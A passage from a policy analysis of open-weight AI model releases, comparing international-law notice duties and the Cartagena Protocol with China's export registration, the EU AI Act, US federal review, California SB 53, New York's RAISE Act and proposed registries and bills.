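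The principle fits a criminal group in country A better than a stranger in country D. If the attacker downloads Alder's model and launches the attack from D, he is using D's territory rather than A's. The upload in A violates nobody's rights by itself, even if one considers it the dangerous act. The knowledge requirement is also fairly demanding. According to UNIDIR, a UN group of government experts wrote in 2021 that a state must be aware of a wrongful cyber operation or have received notice of it in good faith. The experts did not expect governments to monitor everything that happens on their networks.

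*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on human rights law instead. It argues that states must protect people from threats to life that arise on their territory, including threats from AI development, even if no human is behind the threat and the victims live abroad. It bases the duty towards people abroad on the case law of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that states can be held responsible for serious environmental damage outside their borders. The argument is weakest against China and the United States, the most important governments here because most large open-weight models come from those countries, since neither has accepted that court's jurisdiction.

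The most convincing reply is that the duty to prevent harm applies to risks an informed observer could foresee, and testing can make misuse foreseeable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) includes likely misusers in the pre-release assessment. Once Alder's testers have reported that the model helps with attacks on power grids, and anyone can find out how cheaply users strip safeguards, country A can't claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. What country A should do about a private company such as Alder is a separate question of state responsibility.

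Rules on compensation would be much harder to settle than rules on notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability rules confined to one country's territory are increasingly ill-suited to AI, because its development, infrastructure and use are spread across different countries. A duty to notify avoids most of these problems, because one country can tell another what its testers found without accepting blame for crimes that others commit with the model.

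### When every country is a neighbour

The San Juan River dispute involved two countries, but Alder's model could cause harm in any of the 192 other UN member states. Under Article 8, country A would have to notify each of them and wait for its reply.

The duty to notify can still apply when an activity might harm many states. The International Law Commission allowed for several affected states and suggested that governments could pass information through an international organisation when it concerns many of them. A country that can't identify every affected state in time must notify the rest as soon as it can. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent environmental harm is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm", as Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, points out. The Court didn't excuse any country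 on the grounds that its greenhouse gases affect all the others.

One notice to a shared database could reach 192 governments as easily as two. Consultation is much harder to scale, because any affected country can ask for it and each has its own interests to weigh. A workable rule might reserve consultation for countries that meet the standard in Article 11 by documenting their reasons to expect harm. Country B could then explain why its grid was exposed, while a government with only a general worry about AI would receive just the notice.

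Telling everyone also means telling governments that might use the model for attacks. Article 14 would let country A leave out the details, but a hostile government would still learn that Alder's model was good at something dangerous, perhaps months before it could download the weights, and might try to steal them. A short notice period would reduce this danger but leave less time for everyone else to prepare.

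### Nothing to adjust afterwards

The 2001 Articles assume that many hazardous activities are ongoing. For example, inspectors can visit a chemical plant every year and order repairs, and the government can withdraw the plant's permit. Publishing weights takes hours, and afterwards there is no comparable facility to inspect.

This problem is smaller than it looks, because the articles cover planned activities and the most important duties (authorisation, assessment and notice) apply before the activity begins. The International Law Commission also thinks states may have to take precautions against serious or irreversible damage without full scientific certainty. These early steps matter more if a release cannot be undone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* draws the same conclusion about AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* advises developers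 to test in advance what bad actors could do by fine-tuning an open-weight model.

Some duties would also make sense after the upload. Article 12 requires countries to keep exchanging information after an activity ends if it leaves behind something that needs monitoring. The Commission's example is nuclear waste. Published weights are similar, since people may discover new dangers in them later. If a researcher found in 2028 that an Alder model from 2026 could attack a common type of water pump, country A might still have to pass on the warning.

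Assessing each release separately could miss a gradual build-up of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each release seems acceptable. Under the 2001 Articles, each new model would be judged against the threshold of significant harm, and every model in a long series might fall just below it. Governments could address this by requiring notice above a fixed level of capability, regardless of how much risk each model adds.

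### What the Cartagena Protocol offers

Governments already have a treaty on things that can spread after release. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, regulates how living modified organisms, such as seeds with genes from another species, move between countries. Anyone with a few modified seeds can grow more, and the company that developed them can't find every plant. The comparison with weights is limited because plants reproduce by themselves, whereas weights spread only when people copy them.

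The treaty's main procedure is called advance informed agreement. Under Article 7, it applies before the first shipment of an organism that someone intends to release into the importing country's environment, for example seed for planting. It works like this:

- The exporting country notifies the importing country in writing, or makes the exporter do so, with a description of the organism and an assessment of its risks (Article 8).
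- The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice (Article 9). Within the same period, it says whether the shipment needs its written consent or may go ahead after a further wait of at least 90 days.
- If consent is necessary, the importing country has 270 days from receiving the notice to approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline (Article 10).

Silence doesn't count as consent at any stage, and a country may refuse an import even when the science is uncertain. Importing countries therefore have a veto, which the 2001 Articles don't provide.

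A lighter procedure in Article 11 covers crops for food, animal feed or processing, which account for most of the trade. When a government approves such a crop for domestic use, it must inform the other members within 15 days through an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Each member can then decide under its own law whether to import it.

The clearing-house fits a worldwide release much better than advance informed agreement, which applies to shipments with a destination. An upload to Hugging Face is not a shipment and has no set destination. If country A needed the consent of every country where people might download Alder's model, any one of them could block it for all the others. A single database entry would notify every government at once, much as one emailed notice to American officials has been enough for publishing some encryption code.

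But Article 11's timing doesn't suit weights. Governments post notices after they approve a crop, which works because a cargo of maize still has to pass through each importing country's port. Countries have no similar checkpoint for weights once they are public. A rule for weights would have to combine the shared database with notice before release, as in Article 8 of the 2001 Articles.

The Protocol's record shows the obstacles such a rule would face. More than 170 parties have joined, including China and France, but major exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, have not. An agreement on weights that the United States did not join would not cover Amazon, Nvidia and the other American developers. Rules on liability took longer still. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission*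 (2006) presented the 2001 Articles to a group working on the subject, and the resulting agreement took effect only in 2018.

Organisms also cross borders without anyone giving notice. In 2017, Finnish authorities announced that orange petunias on sale in shops were genetically modified. Breeders and garden centres in several countries had been selling such plants for years, apparently without knowing they were modified, and had to destroy their stock. Something similar could happen with derivative models, whose makers may not know or disclose which model they started from.

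The table compares the rules for a dam or reactor under the 2001 Articles, and for a modified organism under the Cartagena Protocol, with the rule that would suit weights.

| Element | Dam or reactor | Modified organism | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm crosses the border | Water or radiation carries it | The organism spreads and reproduces | People download the files and misuse them |
| Countries at risk | Usually a few neighbours | The importing country, then others if the organism spreads | Potentially all |
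| Who gives permission | The state of origin | The importing country, for release into its environment | The state of origin, if its law requires permission |
| Assessment | Before permission | Before the importing country consents | Before the upload, including tests of what fine-tuning could add |
| Notice | To each country likely to suffer harm | To the importing country; for food and feed crops, to all members through a database | To all countries through a database, before the upload |
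| Waiting time | Up to six months for replies | 90 days to acknowledge, 270 to decide | A short fixed period, which governments would have to agree |
| Say for other countries | Consultation without a veto | The importing country can refuse | Consultation for countries with documented reasons |
| Secrets | The state of origin may withhold security and industrial secrets | Business secrets stay confidential, but a summary of the risks does not | Share the type of danger but not instructions for causing it |
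| Danger discovered later | Warn others, repair or shut down | Warn others, contain or destroy what people can find | Warn others and ask hosts to remove the files; copies remain |

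## Which rules already require notice before weights are published?

In China and the European Union, a developer may have to contact the authorities before publishing a powerful model's weights. China's rule dates from October 2026 and is part of its export controls. The EU's rule covers both open and closed models and depends on how much computing went into training. In the United States, a voluntary federal review reportedly leaves out American open-weight models, while California requires a public report by the day of release. No current rule requires a developer to wait after giving notice, or a government to warn another country.

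### Registration in China

China's rule matters most because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. It comes from Announcement No. 48 of October 2026, which led to the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations. The announcement's additions to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports are still a draft, but exporters have had to register exports of those technologies since 16 October.

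According to China's Ministry of Commerce, a company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or passes into foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that a company had started but not finished by 16 October. The announcement doesn't mention uploads to a site like Hugging Face, but an open-weight release looks most like licensing, because the developer attaches a licence that lets people in every country use the model.

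Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to a spokesperson's answers on the commerce ministry's website. The ministry wants to know which technologies companies plan to export, and to guard against risks. The table shows how the ministry's form would apply to an ordinary licence and to an open-weight release.

| What the company must enter | Licence to one foreign customer | Open-weight release |
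|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The customer's name and details | Anyone who downloads the files; only the host has a name |
| Destination | The customer's country | Every country with internet access |
| Technology and its use | The model, for example to answer bank customers' questions | The model; the developer can't know what people will do with it |
| Expected value | The contract price | Nothing for the download itself |

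A company may combine several technologies in one registration if it sends them to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise it should in principle register each export separately. Taken literally, that would require a separate registration for every person who downloads a model, and no company could file them all.

The ministry seems to have found a way around this. On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open release and overseas licensing of several models it had recently released or expected to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). DeepSeek completed registration the same week. Neither company immediately commented when reporters asked (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, 2026), so it isn't clear what they entered as recipient or destination.

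MiniMax registered some models after it had already released them, which gave the ministry no advance warning. The ministry learned of the other models while their release was still planned, but MiniMax may have registered models it hadn't finished training. The announcement's required information doesn't include a release date, test results or an account of what the model could help someone do. An official could learn from such a notice who is publishing a model, but would have to get any information about its dangers from the company separately.

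Businesses nevertheless welcomed the procedure. An analyst at a large brokerage told 财联社 (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, 2026) that some foreign customers had held back because they were unsure whether Chinese models complied with the rules. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign companies said smaller firms had previously guessed where the limits were and acted cautiously. Both expected the first registrations to make sales abroad easier. Their comments are some evidence that a low-burden form of notice can suit developers, although both spoke within days of the registrations, before there were any results to measure.

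Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after registration became compulsory. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters put it above one of the thresholds in the draft catalogue, so Moonshot apparently had to register it. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because the announcement doesn't create a public register. Some details of MiniMax's registration are known, mainly because the company has shareholders to inform.

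### China's draft catalogue

A large model would need an export licence under the draft if it meets any one of three thresholds, as 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, explains:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. A company can count its model's parameters before release, but the model's rank is much harder to know because outsiders usually test a model after it comes out and different tests produce different rankings. A company that must judge for itself whether it is covered could reasonably get the rank wrong.

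The training data matters as well. Chinese law has a category of "important data", whose leak could harm national security or the economy, and a more sensitive category called "core data". A model trained on important data would need a licence whatever its size, and companies could not export a model trained on core data.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. The exemption covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed. It also doesn't cover a model's first upload, because the weights aren't public until then. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past open releases, which fall outside the controls, and future ones, which get automatic licences. Once a developer has published a model, anyone in China can pass on the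 same files without registering.

The spokesperson said the test for an export under China's controls is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad counts as an export because it transfers the weights. Giving foreign customers access through an app or an API on the company's servers doesn't count.

The draft would completely ban some technologies, including the use of AI to generate malicious code and vary it to avoid detection. It would only restrict AI-assisted searching for software flaws. Many frontier models can do some of both, so it is hard to predict how the draft would apply to them. If officials decided that a general-purpose model amounted to a banned technology, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights. If they put it on the restricted list instead, it would qualify for an automatic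 licence. In their answers, the spokesperson didn't explain how to tell banned technologies from restricted ones. Until the catalogue becomes final, the announcement requires only registration for technologies on either list.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and by early December there was no sign of a final catalogue. The previous revision took about a year, from a draft in late 2022 to the final version on 21 December 2023. In that time the ministries narrowed several entries on advanced technology in response to industry comments, according to 段志超, 鲁学振 and colleagues (2024) of the law firm Han Kun. This revision could go faster, because officials began work on it in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies before publishing anything, as the state-television account Yuyuan Tantian reported in October. Two lawyers who took part said the ministries had adjusted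 the AI entries over several months to keep up with the industry, and that companies now mostly want clearer instructions on how to comply.

China designed these controls mainly to keep valuable technology in the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes them as a move to limit the transfer of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. The spokesperson also warned that hostile groups might obtain AI for cyberattacks and threaten "common human security". But a system meant to protect people abroad would presumably collect information on how a model could harm them.

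### Beijing's other ways to stop a release

The Chinese government doesn't need the catalogue to prevent an upload. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government could certainly stop a Chinese company by legal or other means. He concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. One reason may be that a July analysis by the American and British governments found that the best Chinese models lagged significantly in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Webster thinks officials could change their minds if a model threatened Chinese computer systems.

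Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai supports that reading. Xi called for open source and sharing, but he also told the conference to be more aware of risk and to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster sees this as a tension the government hasn't resolved, and he doubts that Xi's support for open weights is unconditional.

China also has an older filing rule, from 2023, for companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, companies wait for clearance before they launch. The rule covers services within China, so it doesn't apply to a developer that only publishes weights. But companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also run chatbots in China, so Chinese officials may know a good deal about a model before its weights are published, though they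 look mainly at political content and other domestic concerns.

### Notice to the European Commission

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, has the clearest duty to notify. The duty covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will.

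Developers often know long before release that a model will cross the threshold, because they plan and pay for computing before training starts. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total computing before the main training run. A developer that plans a three-month run above the threshold could owe its notice before the run begins. That might give officials half a year before anyone can download the model, which is more time than any other rule discussed here can give them.

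According to Recital 112 in the Act's preamble, early information is especially important when a developer plans an open-source release, because the Act's requirements may be harder to apply afterwards. But the notice has to show only that the model meets the threshold. Article 52 does not require the developer to give a release date or say whether it will publish the weights.

Some powerful open-weight models also fall below the EU's threshold. According to Moonshot's 2025 technical report, Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Many large models now use only some of their weights for each token, so a large model doesn't necessarily take a large amount of computation to train.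 The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, but it has to find the model without the developer's notice.

### What the EU's open-source exemption covers

The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must keep for the Commission and for companies that build on their models. It also exempts open-source developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, along with information on the model's structure and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require special permission above a certain number of users.

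This exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The exemption therefore mostly helps people who publish smaller models, and lawmakers could keep it while requiring prior notice for frontier models.

People who adapt someone else's model usually have no extra obligations. Under the guidelines, they become responsible as developers only if their changes take more than a third of the computing used for the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone could publish an altered model on Hugging Face that is more dangerous than the original without having to notify anyone.

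### The EU model report arrives on release day

The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must write a report that describes the model, the tests and the protective measures, explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, and includes outside testers' findings. This report is close to the pre-release assessment that Alder had to complete in the earlier example.

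The Commission's AI Office may get the report as late as the day the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report straight away. This may be early enough for a hosted model, because officials can still read the report and ask the company for changes. But if the company publishes the weights the same day it releases the model, people will have copied them before an official has finished reading the report.

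A developer gives the AI Office more time if it offers a hosted version before releasing the weights. If Moonshot had signed the code, its report would have been due on 24 October, when K3.1 Pro became available to customers, and officials would have had eleven days before the weights were released. Moonshot would also have had good reason to revise the report when it uploaded the weights, since a filter on its servers gives no protection when the model runs on other people's machines.

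The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but it can prove compliance another way, without following the code's timetable for reports.

### Enforcement against developers abroad

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the market.

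These powers apply to models that people can already use, and the Act doesn't require the Commission's consent before a release. If a hosted version goes on sale first and tests reveal a serious danger, the Commission could try to restrict the model before the weights come out. If the weights come out first, an order to withdraw them would have the same limits as Microsoft's attempt to take back WizardLM-2.

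The Act applies to a developer anywhere in the world that puts a model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository can count as doing so. A company like Moonshot would then have to notify the Commission if its model crossed the threshold, and appoint a representative in the EU before release. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no money or staff in Europe, but it has much more influence over Mistral, or over Amazon, which sells cloud services there.

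A developer can also use its licence to keep its model off the EU market. Meta did something similar with Llama 4, whose licence grants no rights in its multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there. Under the guidelines, if the exclusion is clear enough, responsibility falls on a European company that later builds the model into its product, not on the developer. The files still reach Europe, and the licence won't deter someone who wants to use them for a crime.

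### Washington's voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that led to a system for testing powerful models before release. Officials discussed the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. According to people familiar with it, companies are to voluntarily submit closed American models that are among the best at cybersecurity and hacking (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). American open-weight models are exempt.

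Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government had no plans to publish the framework. Companies may therefore disagree with officials about which models belong in the review. Ramkumar's sources expected confusion over what counts as state-of-the-art hacking ability, and thought the framework would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX.

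A voluntary review can still affect when a model comes out. OpenAI postponed its latest models while officials completed the framework. Executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem, because they would have to explain why they hadn't let the government examine the model. Open-weight developers don't face this pressure, since officials haven't invited them to take part.

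The reported reason for the exemption is that the White House wants AI to be safe without slowing innovation. That could justify a light review for every developer, but it doesn't explain why a closed model should be reviewed and an open-weight model with the same abilities should not. If anything, the government has more to gain from testing the open model early, because the developer can't correct it later. MacCarthy wants Washington to review open-weight models too and would remove the exemption.

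The exemption may change little for now. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December, was so far behind the best closed models that it might not have met the standard for hacking ability even without the exemption. The exemption would start to matter if an American company published weights near the frontier. Chinese models fall outside the review in any case, and the American and British governments have to test them without any right to see them early.

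The US briefly had a mandatory notice rule. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies had to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, who held its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The order made no exception for models that developers planned to publish. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Federal export controls don't replace it, since they generally don't cover published material.

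### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of deployment includes publishing weights, because a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can help develop or test it doesn't count as deployment.

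The developer must publish a report on its website before or at deployment. A small company's report can be short, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and explain how much outside testers were involved.

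The report California requires goes to the public, and officials get no earlier copy. Developers may publish it at the same time as the weights, so attackers can read it as soon as defenders can. The state can't block the release, but its attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the report or makes a false statement about the risks.

Another part of SB 53 might incidentally give officials an earlier warning. Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so a report of any danger found in that period could reach the office before the public could download the weights. But the summary covers risks from the company's own use, and many developers publish a model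 less than three months after finishing it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's June 2025 version would have forbidden large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing the bill that December, and the final law mostly follows California's. Large developers will have to register with a new state office and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Publishing weights should count as deployment in New York too, but the law gives the office no power to forbid it.

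Probably few open-weight models reach the two states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reach it with Kimi K2, Moonshot would have had to use more than thirty times as much computing. Export controls on chips make such a training run harder for Chinese companies, and the American companies with the most computing keep their strongest models closed. The state laws would be much more likely to apply to a future open-weight model from one of these American companies than to most of the open-weight models available today.

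### The rules compared

The table includes the Chinese draft because it may soon replace registration.

| Rule | Who must act | Who gets the information | When | Power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Announcement No. 48 | Companies exporting a listed technology | Commerce ministry | Before export | None in the announcement; the government has other means |
| China, draft catalogue | Companies exporting a restricted technology | Licensing officials | Before export, with near-automatic licences for open release | Yes, by refusing a licence; complete ban for some technologies |
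| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing they will | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict a model already on the market |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed and have a model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | By the day the model goes on the market | As under the AI Act |
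| US federal review | Makers of closed American models with top hacking skills, voluntarily | Federal government | Before release | None reported; open-weight models are exempt |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The public | Before or at release | None; fines for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The public and a state office | Before or at release | None; fines |

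The same model could be subject to one of these rules but not the others. Suppose a company called Alder uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 1 trillion parameters, and the model ranks fifteenth in the world. If Alder is French, it must notify the European Commission. If it is in Hangzhou and used no sensitive data, the model isn't on China's list, but Alder must still notify the Commission if it offers the model in the EU. If it is in San Francisco, neither SB 53 nor the federal review covers the release. The thresholds in these rules would stay the same even if testers found that the model helps with attacks on power grids.

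### Do other governments get a warning?

None of these rules requires the authority that receives a notice to pass it to other countries. Chinese companies must tell their ministry which country a technology is going to, but the announcement doesn't require the ministry to contact that country's government. The spokesperson promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, when they need technology for joint projects. That would help members obtain technology but wouldn't give them information about its dangers.

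The EU goes furthest in sharing information. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a government outside the EU can at least learn that a model has crossed the threshold. Member states sit on a board that advises the Commission. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it. This would let it warn Brazil or Japan about a model before release, but the Act doesn't require it to.

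California's emergency office and attorney general may pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 has no similar channel to foreign governments. The American and British governments shared findings from their joint tests of Chinese models, but they are allies, and they did so after the developer had announced its model, without a notice from Beijing. If country B has no such ally, it will usually learn about a release from the developer's announcement.

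## What further notice and assessment duties have been proposed?

The proposals range from requiring a developer to file a form before release to requiring it to wait for a licence. The earliest would mostly have developers provide information, while several American bills from late 2026 would let the government block a model. The proposals that specifically address open weights mostly come from outside Congress, and none would require one government to warn another before a release.

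### Registering a model

Registration is the lightest duty. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, want each government to keep a database of frontier models. A developer would have to enter a model before giving the public access to it, whether through an API or directly. They suggest covering any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
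- Its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time.
- Its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes such work easier.

Kimi K2 falls well short of the first three conditions. But its training took far more than 10²³ operations, so Moonshot would have to register it if someone showed that it makes cyberattacks easier. The same condition would cover Alder's model once testers found that it helps with attacks on power grids. The weakness of this condition is that a developer who never runs such a test may not have to register its model.

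The entry would name the developer and an emergency contact, and give the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, its security measures and the results of any tests the developer ran. Several questions cover openness, such as what the licence allows and whether users can get the weights. The form includes a question about when a deployed model came out, but none about when the developer plans to publish the weights.

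McKernon and colleagues deliberately left licensing and safety standards out of their proposal, so a bad test result would have no automatic consequence. Developers who failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of their annual turnover. Businesses would also have to check that a model is registered before using it, which might work better against a foreign developer that can ignore a fine. The check wouldn't deter someone who wants to use the model for a crime.

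McKernon and colleagues considered requiring earlier registration, as American law already does for new drugs and pesticides. They rejected it because developers train many versions that they never release, and early information would be less reliable. As a result, a company could register a model and upload it later the same day. It seems Moonshot would at least have had to register K3.1 Pro twice, since closed and open versions need separate entries.

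Notices can also serve purposes other than safety. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis proposed in February 2026, would require a notice to the Register of Copyrights before the public release of a new generative model. The notice would summarise the copyrighted works used to build the model (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). Officials can't get this information by downloading the weights, but they would learn little from it about what the model could help someone do.

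### Choosing which models to test

In July 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published advice on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government gather evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act when a model crosses one.

Under the NTIA's proposal, officials would set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are released, and would publish the results where possible. The NTIA advised against basing those criteria on size alone, noting that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests. It lists several possible responses to a failed test without prescribing any one of them, including a licence requirement, a ban on hosting the weights, and measures outside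 AI, such as tighter control of dangerous materials.

The NTIA also wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best within that period. By Raschka's ranking, the runway had shrunk to about three months by December 2026. In that time officials would have to notice the danger in a closed model, measure it and agree on a response. The White House took two months in summer 2026 to turn an executive order into a finished framework for voluntary reviews.

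President Trump revoked the Biden order that had commissioned this advice, but his June 2026 order revived part of it. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that three agencies had to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier. Developers could then submit those models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The administration reportedly considered making the reviews mandatory but decided against it.

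The government now tests closed models but not American open-weight models, which are exempt even though they are the ones the NTIA was writing about. Testing closed models still provides some of the information the NTIA wanted, since it recommended auditing them to learn what open-weight models will probably be able to do later. But officials can't learn from such an audit which open-weight model will be the first to reach those capabilities, or when.

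### Letting evidence decide how open a model is

Özcan and colleagues propose that how open a model is should depend on the evidence that it is safe. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model crossed a risk threshold but was still clearly useful to science, its developer would give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, as some biomedical databases do. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any degree of openness.

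Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a model meets a set standard. The playbook leaves the release decision to the developer and sets no filing date or waiting period, so it is closer to pre-release assessment than to prior approval.

Checking researchers' credentials didn't prevent the LLaMA leak. A sandbox avoids that problem but also prevents some of the work researchers want weights for.

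However, Özcan and colleagues make a good case for common thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help people make weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous. But each company applied its own standard, and nobody outside the companies could check either decision.

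The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, instead proposes rewarding labs with protection from antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. Leading American labs want this protection so that they can work together against security threats, including Chinese firms copying their models.

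This is the only proposal here that aims for more open releases. The schedule would also work as advance notice, since officials would know months ahead roughly when to expect a model. But a company that doesn't want the antitrust protection could keep publishing weights without an evaluation, and Chinese developers would have no reason to take part. A lab that had promised a model by a certain date might also press the evaluators to pass it.

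### Reports, with emergency orders for the worst cases

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million. Its provisions on open models were mainly for gathering information. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* mentions a few cybersecurity studies and reports focused on these models.

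The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how that version would work:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities, restrictions and risks before or when deploying it.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor that the government licenses.
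- If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
- The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. A 90-day order needs a fresh finding each time it is renewed.

The summary doesn't mention open weights, and parts of the bill would work poorly for them. The bill lets a developer publish its report on the day it uploads the weights, when an emergency order would be too late to prevent the release. An earlier order could hold the weights back, but it would have to be renewed for as long as the danger lasted, and if it lapsed once, the developer could make an upload that nobody could reverse. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

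The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once one open-weight model gives a certain kind of help, a developer could argue that the next model giving the same help adds no catastrophic risk. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a single release, but one bad release could make later ones easier to defend.

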